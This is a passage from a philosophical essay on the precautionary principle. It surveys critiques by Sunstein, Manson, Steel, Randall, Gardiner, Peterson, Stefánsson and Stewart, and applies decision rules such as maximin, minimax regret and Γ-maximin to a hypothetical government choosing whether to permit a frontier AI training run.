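John Harris and Søren Holm reached a similar conclusion in a 2002 paper on extending the human lifespan. Ahteensuu reports that they denied the principle could justify pausing the development of new technologies, because it is incoherent as a rule for decisions, a rule for beliefs and a moral principle. Their objection to it as a rule for beliefs, which is separate from the problem of competing risks, is that someone who always gives extra weight to evidence of danger will end up with a distorted picture of the world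 and may do more harm as a result.

Manson made a more abstract version of the charge against what he called the catastrophe principle, which requires a remedy whenever nobody can rule out a catastrophe given what they know. The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might be punished forever. A standard reply is that there might instead be a God who rewards those who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe out of prudence. Bare possibilities of this kind can count against any course of action. Similarly, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe in the long run.

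Sunstein and Manson describe different defects. Manson's objection requires only dangers that nobody can rule out, so a principle that ignored far-fetched dangers would avoid it. That principle would still face Sunstein's objection, because most of his examples are dangers that informed people take seriously.

Some defenders of precaution think Sunstein is attacking a principle nobody holds. Sachs (2011) calls Sunstein's definition a caricature in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. Sachs's version applies only to serious threats, and it sets up a presumption in favour of regulation that the proponent of an activity can overcome. American law already treats new medicines and pesticides this way. Companies may not sell a new medicine until they have satisfied the Food and Drug Administration. Neither system has caused paralysis, and the United States still has a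 very innovative drug industry.

Sachs is right that people can follow a strong precautionary rule, but the example of drug licensing doesn't fully answer Sunstein. Officials can apply the rule because the law specifies which risk to guard against. Patients who die waiting for a good drug do not trigger a precautionary rule against licensing. Sachs sensibly expects legislators to consider such trade-offs before they pass the law, but then their judgment settles the hard question before anyone applies the principle.

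### One training run and two catastrophes

Suppose a company asks a government for permission to train a model with ten times as much computing power as any before it. If the government agrees, someone might use the model to design a germ that kills hundreds of millions of people. If it refuses, a natural epidemic might kill just as many because the model that would have found a vaccine in time was never trained, or a less careful developer abroad might train a similar model first and lose control of it.

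Manson's catastrophe principle forbids the government to permit the run, since nobody can rule out the engineered germ. It also forbids a ban, since nobody can rule out the missing vaccine or the careless rival. Compromises are forbidden too, because a model trained under close supervision might still escape, and the epidemic might arrive during a year's delay. Every option could conceivably lead to catastrophe, so the principle permits none of them.

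One might answer that the two catastrophes are morally different, because a state that permits the run helps to cause a harm, whereas a state that bans it only fails to provide a benefit. Many people think it's worse to kill someone than to fail to rescue them. Steel rejects this defence because regulating is also an action. If the ban leads to deaths, the government has caused harm by acting, and it acted out of a duty to protect people, which this defence treats as the weaker kind of duty. The objection seems sound for governments, but a company that launches a dangerous project would have trouble using it as an excuse.

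### A plausibility threshold

The simplest repair is to ignore any danger that lacks some minimum of evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Resnik's view that people should take reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible. A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, based for example on precedent, analogy or how well it fits with what people already know. A threat can be plausible in this sense even if it will almost certainly never happen.

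In the training-run example, the threshold helps if the evidence for one danger is much stronger than the evidence for the other. Suppose testers found that the company's last model gave novices real help in making dangerous germs, while the vaccine is only a hope. Then only the engineered germ passes the threshold, and the principle can support a ban without contradicting itself. But if the last model also sped up the design of two vaccines, both dangers are plausible, and the principle again counts against both banning the run and allowing it. Steel raises this objection to every fixed threshold, because the contradiction returns whenever the harm from the precaution is also well enough supported to pass. Sunstein's strong version already includes a minimal threshold, and he still finds it paralysing.

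Raising the threshold creates another difficulty. Turner and Hartzell warn that a principle that requires a lot of evidence before something counts as a threat will no longer apply in the uncertain cases for which people wanted it. Regulators who had to wait for an AI-designed germ to make someone ill would be in the same position as those who waited for proof about asbestos. Somebody has to set the threshold between idle speculation and proof, and the word "plausible" does not specify where.

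### Consistency and proportionality

Steel's own revision of the principle lets the threshold vary. He treats damage, knowledge and remedy as adjustable parts, and requires that the precaution be proportional to the threat. Proportionality consists of *consistency* and *efficiency*. Consistency means that a version of the principle may not recommend a precaution if the same version also recommends against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass that test.

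To find a usable version, a regulator first sets a safety target and counts any failure to meet it as the harm. The regulator then looks for the least demanding knowledge condition under which the principle does not condemn its own remedy. For the training run, the target might be that no decision about the model leads to an epidemic with more than a million deaths. The steps would go like this:

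1. The regulator first tries the rule "if an activity could possibly lead to such an epidemic, ban it." The ban could possibly lead to one as well, by preventing a vaccine, so the rule fails the consistency test.
2. The regulator next tries "if there is some scientific evidence that an activity will lead to such an epidemic, ban it." If there is evidence about germs and none about vaccines, the ban passes.
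3. If there is good evidence about vaccines too, the ban fails again, and the regulator has to look for a different remedy. The government might let the run go ahead on condition that the company guards the model against theft and allows only vetted laboratories to use its biological abilities. As long as there is no comparable evidence that these conditions would themselves cause an epidemic, they pass.

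This procedure is an improvement because it requires the regulator to hold the dangers of restraint to the same standard of evidence as the dangers of the technology. It also has the regulator look for precautions that do not bring an equally well-supported danger of their own, rather than just choose between permitting and banning the technology. But if there were equally good evidence that every option could lead to catastrophe, Steel's principle would avoid contradiction by recommending none of them.

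Steel's version of the principle is much more complicated than "better safe than sorry." Applying it requires a search through many possible rules, and the result depends on the safety target. A target of a thousand deaths might rule out conditions that a target of a million allows. The regulator also has to decide whether a laboratory test and an economist's forecast are equally strong evidence, and Steel's requirements do not settle that.

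### Matching the remedy to the evidence

Alan Randall, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also summarises, proposes a graded remedy: if the evidence is stronger than some level E, and the threat is more serious than some level T, then the response should be more potent than some level R. Sunstein suggests developing weak precaution in a similar way: weak evidence might justify only further research, stronger evidence a duty to disclose the danger, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls. Grading the response makes the line between weak and strong precaution less important, because the same principle can be mild or severe depending on what people know. It also resembles Mill's practice of accepting a light burden, such as a poisons register, on weaker evidence than he would require for a heavy one.

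Randall adds that a good remedy should produce new evidence as well as protection. The more likely a remedy is to teach people something, the less evidence they need before using it. A ban on the training run would prevent the harm but reveal little about whether the model would have been dangerous, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist. The government could instead let the company train the model in stages, with a halt for testing after each, and Randall's reasoning would justify this on weaker evidence than a ban would need. But training in stages is a safe way to learn only if the partly trained model is not already dangerous. If it could escape, or if a thief could copy it, the experiment itself might cause the harm.

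Randall reserves his full principle for disproportionate and usually asymmetric harm, where the danger lies mostly on one side. The government could use it against the run if the engineered germ was much worse than anything a ban might cause. If the two dangers are about equal in size and in evidence, the case goes back to ordinary risk management, which depends on probabilities that nobody has. Under Randall's scheme, a regulator should respond more strongly as the evidence and the threat grow, but somebody still has to assign values to E, T and R. Two conscientious officials could therefore both follow Randall and disagree about whether a worrying laboratory result justifies a warning or a ban.

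### Precaution for catastrophes only

A different kind of repair limits precaution to catastrophes. LSE's *Risky Business* defends this limit with the example of crossing a road. The worst outcome for a pedestrian is very bad, but it is bounded and local, so ordinary risk management can deal with it, and precaution is reserved for harms that could spread. The limit answers many of Sunstein's examples, because the small risks that every regulation creates would not trigger a principle that applies only to catastrophes.

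Sunstein himself later proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle. As Sachs summarises it, policy makers should identify worst-case dangers and act against the catastrophic ones, provided that the cost is not huge and the money is not needed for more pressing problems. Sachs objects that this principle would rarely apply, because preventing a catastrophe is usually expensive. Stephen Gardiner proposes choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only under strict conditions. Steel makes a similar complaint about this proposal, arguing that nobody needs a principle to recommend a precaution that is cheap and certain to prevent disaster.

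For the training run, Sunstein's version would favour cheap measures such as guarding the model against theft. Whether it would favour a ban depends on whether the lost benefits count as a "huge" cost, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about that. Limiting the principle to catastrophes doesn't resolve the deadlock either, because both feared outcomes are catastrophic.

Lauren Hartzell-Nichols (the Hartzell of Turner and Hartzell) has proposed a more detailed version. She gives up the search for a single precautionary principle and defends one for catastrophic harm, with eight conditions that cover what counts as a catastrophe, how much people must know about it, and which precautions are appropriate. Under a separate framework, decision makers should use all available sources of information, list every possible precaution, judge how effective each would be, and name who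 is responsible for carrying it out. A government that followed it would have to consider permission, a ban, and every precaution in between, and could reject a ban whose own dangers were too great. The framework would guide officials, but they would still have to make the decision themselves.

Both versions cover fewer harms. A model that helped criminals defraud millions of people, or made many of its users depressed, might do enormous harm without causing a catastrophe in the relevant sense, and its regulator would have to look elsewhere for guidance. Steel has a more theoretical worry about dividing precaution into many principles. If these principles have something important in common, it should be possible to state it as a general principle, and if they don't, calling them all "precautionary" means little. This seems less serious for a legislator, who can use a good rule about catastrophes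 without knowing what it shares with other precautionary principles.

### Whether precision costs plausibility

Turner and Hartzell suspected in 2004 that repairs of this kind would never fully succeed. They thought the principle was plausible only because it was vague, and that each attempt to make it precise exposed it to a new objection. They tried to improve the Wingspread statement one step at a time.

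The statement does not specify who should take the precautions, so they assigned the duty to whoever carries out the activity or contributes to it. But it is unclear who counts as contributing. A shopper who buys genetically modified food might, and so might an official who fails to regulate it. Next they asked what a precaution is. It could mean giving up the activity, making the harm less likely or smaller, or preparing to repair it afterwards. They tried requiring whatever the person responsible judged most effective, but someone who doesn't understand how a harm comes about can hardly know what would prevent it. This problem gets worse when a principle applies on less evidence, because people will know less about which remedy to use. Finally, since it is almost always possible to be more careful, they limited the duty to the most cost-effective measures. That brought back the comparison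 of costs and benefits, which the principle was supposed to replace when nobody knows enough to make that comparison.

The difficulty about remedies is severe for AI. If nobody understands how a model might escape its developers' control, nobody can be confident that a particular safeguard would prevent the escape. A rule that applied on very weak evidence might require a company to spend heavily on measures that do nothing.

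Ahteensuu replies that principles are normally vague. Following Ronald Dworkin, he distinguishes a principle, which gives a reason for a decision but can be outweighed, from a rule, which dictates a result. Officials still use the idea of sustainable development, for example, although it has several competing definitions. Courts and agencies make such ideas more exact over time by applying them to cases. He also thinks the precautionary principle should apply to precautions themselves, so that officials reject any precaution that plausibly creates an unacceptable risk.

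This is a fair defence of precaution as a general aim of policy, but it is less useful to a company that needs to know whether it may start training next month, or to an official who has no earlier cases to consult because nobody has built such a model. Turner and Hartzell reported that they had not found a precise and plausible version of the principle, which does not prove that none exists, and Steel's and Randall's later proposals are better than anything they considered. But both proposals avoid paralysis by leaving the people who apply them to decide how much harm is too much and how good the evidence has to be. For a catastrophe with no precedent, those people must decide without a reliable probability.

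## Choosing without probabilities, and whether precaution is incoherent

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without a reliable probability. To see how the rules differ, suppose a government has to decide whether to let a company proceed with a training run or make it pause, and that the model will turn out to be either safe or catastrophic. The table gives the utility of each result, a number for how good or bad it is. All the utilities in this section are invented, and different ones could change the answers.

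| | The model is safe | The model is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1000 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 |

If the government knew the probabilities, it could choose the option with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If p is the probability that the model is catastrophic, proceeding has an expected utility of 100(1 − p) − 1000p, or 100 − 1100p, and pausing has an expected utility of 0. The two are equal at the break-even probability of 1/11, about 9.1%. The government does better on average to proceed if p is lower than this and to pause if it is higher.

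A regulator who can't estimate p may still know whether it is above or below 1/11, and that is enough to decide. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Analysts have no idea where in that range the benefits fall, but the rule is worth having even at the low end. Break-even analysis doesn't help when p could be above or below the threshold. The threshold also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If the catastrophe counted as −1,000,000 instead of −1000, the break-even probability would be about one in 10,000, so people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the run because they rate the worst outcome differently.

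### Rules that use no probabilities

Four well-known rules do without probabilities altogether, or make them up.

- **Maximin** selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst result of proceeding is −1000 and the worst result of pausing is 0, so the government should pause.
- **Minimax regret** compares each result with the best the government could have had in the same circumstances, and calls the shortfall regret. If the model is catastrophic, proceeding brings a regret of 1000. If it is safe, pausing brings a regret of 100. The rule selects the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is again to pause.
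- **Equal probabilities** treats every possibility as equally likely when nobody knows better. Proceeding is then worth −450, and the government should pause.
- **The Hurwicz rule** takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes. The weight on the worst is α, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses pessimism. Proceeding scores 100 − 1100α, so the government should pause unless α is below 1/11.

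Maximin needs the least information, because it only requires people to rank the outcomes. But it ignores everything except the worst case, so it would still favour a pause if a safe model were worth a million instead of 100. Minimax regret takes lost benefits into account, and would favour proceeding if a safe model were worth more than 1000. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke preferred minimax regret as a version of precaution for this reason, whereas Sven Ove Hansson defended maximin because he thought that taking precautions means avoiding the worst case. However, minimax regret works only if people can say how much better one outcome is than another, because calculating regret means subtracting one outcome's value from another's.

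Sunstein calls the rule of equal probabilities arbitrary, because having no reason to think one outcome more likely than another is not a reason to think them equally likely. In the training run example, an official who lists two possibilities, safe and catastrophic, gives catastrophe a probability of one half. Another official, who knows just as much about the danger, might divide "safe" into eleven possibilities according to which industry the model would help most. Catastrophe then has a probability of one in twelve, and the rule favours proceeding. Greg Bognar nevertheless argues that assigning equal probabilities and maximising expected utility gives the same advice as a careful version of maximin wherever that version applies, and also covers other cases. The encyclopedia's reply is Hansson's "tuxedo fallacy", the mistake of treating real uncertainty as though one were in a casino,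 where the odds are known.

The law professor Daniel Farber turned the Hurwicz rule into a version of precaution, which *Uncertainty* (Farber 2012) calls the α-precautionary principle. Farber reduces it to three questions: what is the best outcome plausible enough to consider, what is the worst, and how optimistic or pessimistic should we be in balancing them? If α is 1, only the worst case counts and the rule becomes maximin. Farber applied the rule to climate change with a very optimistic α of 0.01, a best case in which warming brings a benefit of $1 trillion, and a worst case in which it destroys $1,000 trillion. Doing nothing still came out as a loss of about $9 trillion. For nanotechnology, which might bring extraordinary benefits as well as serious harm, Farber recommended a milder approach, with more safety research and limits on public exposure but no attempt to stop development.

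AI resembles nanotechnology in its possible benefits and climate change in its possible harms, so Farber's two examples don't settle what to do about it. The principle is attractive because a minister can understand α and has to defend it in public, instead of leaving an expert to hide the same judgment in a model. But α measures an attitude, so no laboratory result can show that the minister chose the wrong value.

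### Using a range of probabilities

Other rules suit bounded uncertainty. Suppose the government's advisers know only that p is between 1% and 20%. The expected utility of proceeding is then between 89 and −120, and the expected utility of pausing is 0.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed keeping every option that has the highest expected utility under at least one of the permissible probabilities. He called these options E-admissible. Proceeding is best if p is below 1/11, and pausing is best above it. The range includes values on both sides of 1/11, so both options are E-admissible and Levi's test rules out neither.

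Γ-maximin (pronounced "gamma-maximin") does settle the choice. It selects the option whose lowest expected utility anywhere in the range is highest. Proceeding has an expected utility as low as −120, while pausing has an expected utility of 0, so under this rule the government should pause.

Unlike ordinary maximin, Γ-maximin responds to evidence. If better tests narrowed the range to between 1% and 5%, the expected value of proceeding would be at least 45, and the rule would then favour proceeding. Maximin would still favour a pause, since the worst outcome would be as bad as before. When people have a single probability, Γ-maximin is the same as maximising expected utility, and when they can't rule out any probability at all, it is the same as maximin. Stewart (2025) suggests in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that Γ-maximin could therefore connect precaution with ordinary decision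 theory.

### When pausing can also lead to catastrophe

In the example so far, pausing carries no risk, an assumption that critics of strong precaution reject. A third possibility is that the company's model would be safe but a pause would give a careless rival time to cause the catastrophe. In that case, proceeding is worth 100 and pausing is worth −1000.

Maximin now gives a tie, because the worst outcome of each option is −1000. Minimax regret now favours proceeding. The most the government could regret about proceeding is still 1000, but if a pause let the rival cause the catastrophe, the regret would be 1100, the catastrophe plus the benefit given up. The Hurwicz rule also favours proceeding for every α below 1, because the worst outcomes are equal and proceeding has the better best outcome, so even an extremely pessimistic minister following Farber would let the run go ahead.

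None of these results depends on how likely the rival is to cause a catastrophe. A barely plausible story about a rival can therefore reverse the recommendation, and much of the argument would shift to whether that story deserves a column in the table. Rough probabilities would give the rival's catastrophe weight in proportion to its likelihood. If q is the probability that a pause leads to the rival's catastrophe, pausing is worth −1000q. With q at 10%, the break-even probability of catastrophe from the company's own model rises from 9.1% to about 18.2%. With q at 0.1%, it hardly changes.

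The government might avoid the dilemma by letting the company train in stages and stop if a test finds danger. Suppose testing lowers the payoff by 20 whatever happens and is quick enough that the rival doesn't get ahead.

| | The model is safe | The model is catastrophic | A pause lets a rival cause the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1000 | 100 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | −1000 |
| Staged testing that always detects the danger | 80 | −20 | 80 |

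Maximin and minimax regret both select staged testing. Its worst outcome is −20 and its largest regret is 20, while the other two options risk a catastrophe and a regret of at least 1000.

Real tests can miss dangers. If the company trains a catastrophic model and the tests miss the danger, the result is the catastrophe plus the cost of testing, or −1020. Including this outcome has a strange effect on both rules.

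| | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −1000 | 1000 |
| Pause | −1000 | 1100 |
| Staged testing that can miss the danger | −1020 | 1020 |

Maximin now ranks staged testing last, and minimax regret favours proceeding without any tests. It's hard to see these results as cautious, since they hold even if the tests would catch 999 of every 1,000 dangerous models. Neither rule depends on how often a test fails.

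A rough bound on the failure rate is enough to avoid the absurdity. Suppose p is between 1% and 20% and the tests miss at most a tenth of dangerous models. Staged testing is then worth at least 40, while proceeding could be worth −120 and pausing is worth at most 0, so Γ-maximin selects staged testing. If the tests might miss more than 30% of dangerous models and the rival were not a real threat, the rule would favour a pause again. Modest evidence about how well the tests work can therefore help a regulator more than a long argument about which rule to adopt under complete uncertainty.

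### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Hardly anyone defends maximin as a rule for every decision. The political philosopher John Rawls thought it suited only unusual circumstances, which he described in *A Theory of Justice*, and Gardiner took most of his own strict conditions from that description. His Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle recommends maximin when four conditions hold:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
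2. The people choosing care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with two options. With the first, you either get $100 or get shot, and with the second, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the chances, the extra $50 isn't worth the possibility of being shot. If you knew the chance of being shot was one in ten million, you might take the first option.

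Frontier AI meets the third condition if the feared outcome is a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Whether it meets the first and fourth depends on the evidence about each danger. The second is the hardest to meet. Gardiner thought climate change met it because the world economy could manage the large cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein doubts this even for climate change, because a government that did everything it could to avoid the worst case would raise energy prices and probably cause considerable poverty and unemployment. He thinks eliminating the worst cases from AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

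Sunstein is surely right about a permanent ban, because someone with a disease that a future model could help to cure cares more than a little about the difference between 100 and 0. A short delay would give up less, since most of the gains would still arrive later, and a rule that removed one dangerous ability from a model might give up even less. AI can therefore meet the second condition when the restraint is brief or narrow, though even a brief delay may be fatal to some patients. The condition also assumes that maximin guarantees a minimum, which a pause does not do if a rival might cause the same catastrophe in the meantime.

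Jonathan Aldred offers another reading of the second condition, in which people care little about the gains because some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. AI would easily meet the condition on this reading, but only because the reading assumes what critics of precaution dispute.

### Sunstein's case against maximin

Sunstein agrees with Steel that Gardiner's principle is close to trivial when all its conditions hold, because the disputed cases are those in which precaution would mean giving up a lot. But Sunstein defends maximin against one popular objection. Economists replied to Rawls that only people with infinite risk aversion would follow it, since everyone else would accept a tiny chance of a terrible outcome for a big enough gain. Sunstein answers that this assumes the chance is known to be tiny, whereas under pure uncertainty the probability is unknown. The economists'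 objection still has some force when people know a range for the probability. If p lay between 0.02% and 0.05%, proceeding with the training run would be worth at least 99, and refusing it because of the worst case would look extreme.

Sunstein himself objects to maximin because of the benefits it gives up. Suppose that a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the probabilities. Under maximin, the government would ban it, though a country can easily survive losing $10 million. Regulators should also consider the best cases, which Sunstein says may include "miracles". A new technology might end a disease or make clean energy cheap, and if regulators take unlikely-sounding disasters seriously because the probabilities are unknown, they should take these benefits just as seriously for the same reason.

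The cost of precaution can be uncertain too, and precautions against many dangers compete for the same money. Sunstein imagines a society that faces ten, twenty or a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with as many lesser disasters, some of which have a 90% chance of happening. If the society followed maximin, it would spend heavily on the catastrophes, and dealing with even one of them might leave no money for the likely but lesser disasters.

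Sunstein's alternative is a rough comparison that uses no probabilities. A regulator asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much the country would lose by avoiding it. Maximin makes most sense when the options have very different worst cases and fairly similar best cases, and the precaution is not ruinous. If two options have similar worst cases and one has a much better best case, Sunstein would choose that one. This comparison requires people to judge roughly how much better or worse one outcome is than another, which may be difficult when one outcome is the end of civilisation.

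Sunstein nevertheless endorses "strong protective measures" when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He names AI as an example, and he is willing to accept that people may take too many precautions. That attitude is sensible for a measure that the government can withdraw after a year, but it is harder to reconcile with his own point about miracles when the measure is a ban that lasts for decades.

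### Peterson's charge of incoherence

The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more formal objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He argued that even mild versions of the principle conflict with other requirements that any good decision rule should meet. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), Boyer-Kassem points out that the principle doesn't contradict itself, so "inconsistent with other conditions" is more accurate than "incoherent".

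Peterson's theorems require only that people can sometimes judge one outcome to be more likely than another. They don't use numerical probabilities, and the percentages below are included only to make the cases easier to follow.

#### Catastrophes of different sizes

Peterson considered a version of precaution with two parts. If one option is more likely than another to lead to a catastrophe, the decision-maker should choose the other. If both are equally likely to, the decision-maker should treat them as equally good. Peterson considered this together with the requirement that, other things being equal, an option is better the less likely its bad outcome is.

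Suppose a company could run its training programme in two ways. Plan A has a 7% chance of killing a million people and a 3% chance of killing everyone. Plan B reverses the probabilities, with a 3% chance of killing a million people and a 7% chance of killing everyone. Each plan has a 10% chance of some catastrophe, so the precautionary rule ranks them equally. But Plan A is obviously better, since it makes the worse catastrophe less likely. The other requirement therefore rules out Plan B, so no one can obey both it and the precautionary rule.

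A defender can easily drop the part of the rule about ties and admit that some catastrophes are worse than others. This helps only partly, because the rest of the rule also ignores how bad a catastrophe is. If Plan C had an 11% chance of killing a million people and Plan D had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the rule would still favour Plan D. A defensible version of precaution has to consider both the size and the likelihood of a catastrophe, which makes it look more like the ordinary weighing of costs and benefits.

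#### Trading danger for benefits

Peterson's more important theorem concerns a weaker rule, which he thought no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject. The rule applies when two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes and neither catastrophe is unlikely enough to ignore. If one option is sufficiently more likely to lead to catastrophe, the rule is to choose the other. Peterson deliberately left "sufficiently" vague.

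He showed that this rule conflicts with a small set of other conditions. The contentious one, which he called an Archimedean condition, allows some trade-offs between danger and benefit. Under this condition, if a better outcome becomes more likely relative to a good one, some increase in the likelihood of catastrophe would exactly cancel the improvement.

Suppose a government can license one of two models. Each could bring modest benefits, great benefits or a catastrophe.

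| | Modest benefits | Great benefits | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Ambitious model | 6% | 90% | 4% |

If two percentage points count as "sufficiently more likely", the precautionary rule rejects the ambitious model however great its benefits, even if they include a cure for most cancers. Anyone who thinks a large enough benefit could make up for two extra percentage points of danger can't accept the rule without exceptions.

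Steel accepts Peterson's rule as a consequence of his own version of precaution and rejects the Archimedean condition. If officials can only sort outcomes into "excellent", "good", "poor" and "catastrophic", and evidence into "strong", "some" and "minimal", any judgment they make about how much extra danger would exactly cancel a given benefit would be arbitrary.

The point about exactness is fair, but Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, shows that it does little to help the defender. Peterson's rule still leads people to rank options in a circle if some benefit could *at least* make up for some increase in danger, and people can judge that without precise measurements. Stefánsson observes that most people support AI research, although they know that experts have warned of catastrophe, because they value safer roads and more accurate medical diagnoses.

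A government might face three generations of a model, each far more useful than the last, with a 2%, 3% and 4% chance of catastrophe respectively. A difference of one percentage point is too small to trigger the precautionary rule, so the government can reasonably judge the second generation at least as good as the first, and the third at least as good as the second. But the two-point difference between the first and the third does trigger the rule, which requires the government to prefer the first. If the government licensed one generation at a time, it would end up with a model it would have refused at the start.

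A defender who accepts this result has to give up transitivity, the principle that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can be exploited. If the government strictly preferred each new generation to the one before, someone could charge it for each upgrade, charge it again to go back to the first, and start over.

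A fixed limit on acceptable danger avoids the circle. Suppose the government prefers any option with at most a 5% chance of catastrophe to any option above that limit. Stefánsson shows that this rule conflicts with the principle that an option at least as good as another in every separate part should be at least as good overall. Two unrelated projects that each carry a 3% chance of catastrophe would both pass. Together they carry a chance of about 5.9%, so the government would approve each project on its own but have to refuse the pair, even though the projects don't interact.

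In practice, a regulator with a fixed limit can't safely judge each application as it arrives. It would have to consider every project it will ever license at once, which is impossible. Stefánsson's example is a planner who approves farm chemicals one by one, and a licensing office for AI models would be in the same position. The office could set a limit on the total danger and divide it among companies, much as governments do with pollution permits, but it would then need to measure each model's danger fairly precisely.

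### Boyer-Kassem's objections and Stewart's theorems

Boyer-Kassem rejects Peterson's conclusion on three grounds. One is that Peterson's rule considers only the *most likely* catastrophe for each option. Boyer-Kassem's example is a leak at a nuclear power station that a repair team could fix in two ways. To put numbers on it, suppose the first method kills the team in any of eight different situations, each with a probability of 5%, and the second kills them in one situation with a probability of 20%. Peterson's rule compares 5% with 20% and favours the first method, which no sensible advocate of precaution would choose, because its total risk is 40%, twice that of the second.

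The example shows that Peterson's rule is not an adequate general statement of precaution, but it doesn't rescue the precautionary principle, because Peterson's critics and defenders can restrict the rule to cases in which each option has only one possible catastrophe. Stefánsson argues that any plausible general principle would imply the rule in those simple cases, and an unacceptable consequence in a simple case counts against the principle that implies it.

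A more serious objection is that precaution is meant for cases in which nobody can list all the outcomes. Peterson's theorems assume such a list, so Boyer-Kassem thinks they miss the cases that matter most, such as the unforeseen damage to the ozone layer. Alan Randall similarly complains that Peterson tested precaution under conditions ideal for ordinary risk management. Stefánsson concedes that the results don't apply to decisions in which people can't compare likelihoods at all. Stewart concedes less, replying that the list of outcomes may be provisional and vague, but that precaution has no interesting application without some idea of what might happen. Stewart seems right, because a government that can't even roughly describe what it fears can't tell which option is the cautious one.

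Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that the Archimedean condition begs the question. He argues that calling an outcome catastrophic means that benefits can't compensate for it. Catastrophes and benefits are *incommensurable*, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale, so an advocate of precaution will reject the condition from the start. Peterson replied that someone could probably construct a similar theorem for incommensurable values, but Boyer-Kassem doubted it.

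Stewart has proved two such theorems. Peterson assumed that people can rank every option against every other, but Stewart assumes only that, given a set of options, people can say which ones are acceptable to choose. This allows for incommensurable values. Suppose officials have two defensible ways of weighing cures against danger, and nothing tells them which to use. If the cautious model is better on one weighing and the ambitious model is better on the other, officials may regard both as acceptable without claiming that either is better or that the two are equal. Stewart also allows for deep uncertainty, in which there may be a set of probability assignments instead of just one. One outcome then counts as more likely than another only if it is more likely under every assignment in the set, so many pairs of outcomes cannot be ranked by likelihood.

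The conflicts remain under these weaker assumptions. Stewart's first theorem is that the rule about equally likely catastrophes is inconsistent with the requirement to prefer lesser catastrophes to greater ones, as in Plans A and B. His second is that the rule against sufficiently greater danger is inconsistent with the modest claim that, in *at least one* pair of options with the same possible outcomes and a single possible catastrophe, the option that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is acceptable. Officials who consider the ambitious model acceptable have found such a pair, whether they think that model is better than the cautious one or impossible to compare with it.

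The proof of the second theorem takes only a few lines, because the precautionary rule forbids the more dangerous option in every such case and the other premise permits it in at least one. Stewart has mainly shown how little a person has to concede before the rule fails, rather than found a contradiction hidden in it. A defender of the rule can't appeal to incommensurability and must deny that any benefit ever makes a sufficiently greater chance of catastrophe acceptable. For AI, this would rule out the ambitious model even if it would save more lives each year than the extra danger could be expected to take. Stefánsson finds the view too implausible to discuss seriously, and notes that Steel himself says defenders of precaution dismiss such absolutism as an unfair distortion of their position.

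The alternative is to keep the trade-offs and, like Ahteensuu, treat precaution as a reason that other reasons can outweigh. This seems better, but officials then need another way to judge when the benefits are large enough.

### Trade-offs first, precaution second

Stewart suggests that the conflict arises because people try to weigh trade-offs and apply precaution at the same time. They could instead weigh the trade-offs first, then use precaution to choose among the remaining options. In his version, the first step discards every option that is not E-admissible, and the second applies Γ-maximin to the rest.

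In the original choice between proceeding and pausing, with p between 1% and 20%, both options pass the first step and the second step selects pausing. If the range is 1% to 5%, only proceeding passes, so the second step makes no difference. The less people know, the wider the range of probabilities they have to allow, and the more options tend to reach the second step. The rule is therefore most cautious when people know least, and with a single known probability it becomes ordinary maximisation of expected utility. It avoids the contradiction because it satisfies the precautionary rule in Stewart's second theorem only some of the time.

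Paul Bartha and several co-authors have proposed the reverse order, in which people avoid catastrophe first and maximise expected utility second. Applied strictly, this order would favour a pause even if p were certainly below 5%, because pausing carries no danger in the original example. Stewart expects committed advocates of precaution to prefer Bartha's order, and people who start from expected utility to prefer his own.

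Stewart's order can discard an option that a cautious government would want. Suppose the company's model might cause a catastrophe if the government lets the company proceed, and a rival might cause one if the company pauses. The two chances add up to 20%, but nobody knows how to divide the 20% between them. Depending on the division, the expected utility of proceeding is between −120 and 100, and that of pausing is between −200 and 0. The government could also join an international inspection scheme that would prevent both catastrophes but would cost so much that its utility is −80 in every case. Under any division, either proceeding or pausing has an expected utility of at least about −57, so the inspection scheme is never the best option and the first step discards it. Γ-maximin then selects proceeding, whose lowest expected utility is −120, over pausing, whose lowest is −200.

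If the government had applied Γ-maximin to all three options, it would have chosen the inspection scheme and guaranteed itself −80. Stewart acknowledges that some people will object to any strict order of steps, because they think a large gain in either security or the trade-offs is worth some loss in the other. He does not know of anyone who has yet turned that view into a precise and coherent rule.

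## Extending the harm principle from known risks to unknown ones

A government may know which option is best and still have no right to force it on anyone. Mill gave no rule for how probable a harm must be before society may coerce people to prevent it, and later philosophers in his tradition tried to provide one. A few have since argued that the state may coerce people even when nobody knows the probability, if the possible harm is grave enough.

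### Feinberg's sliding scale

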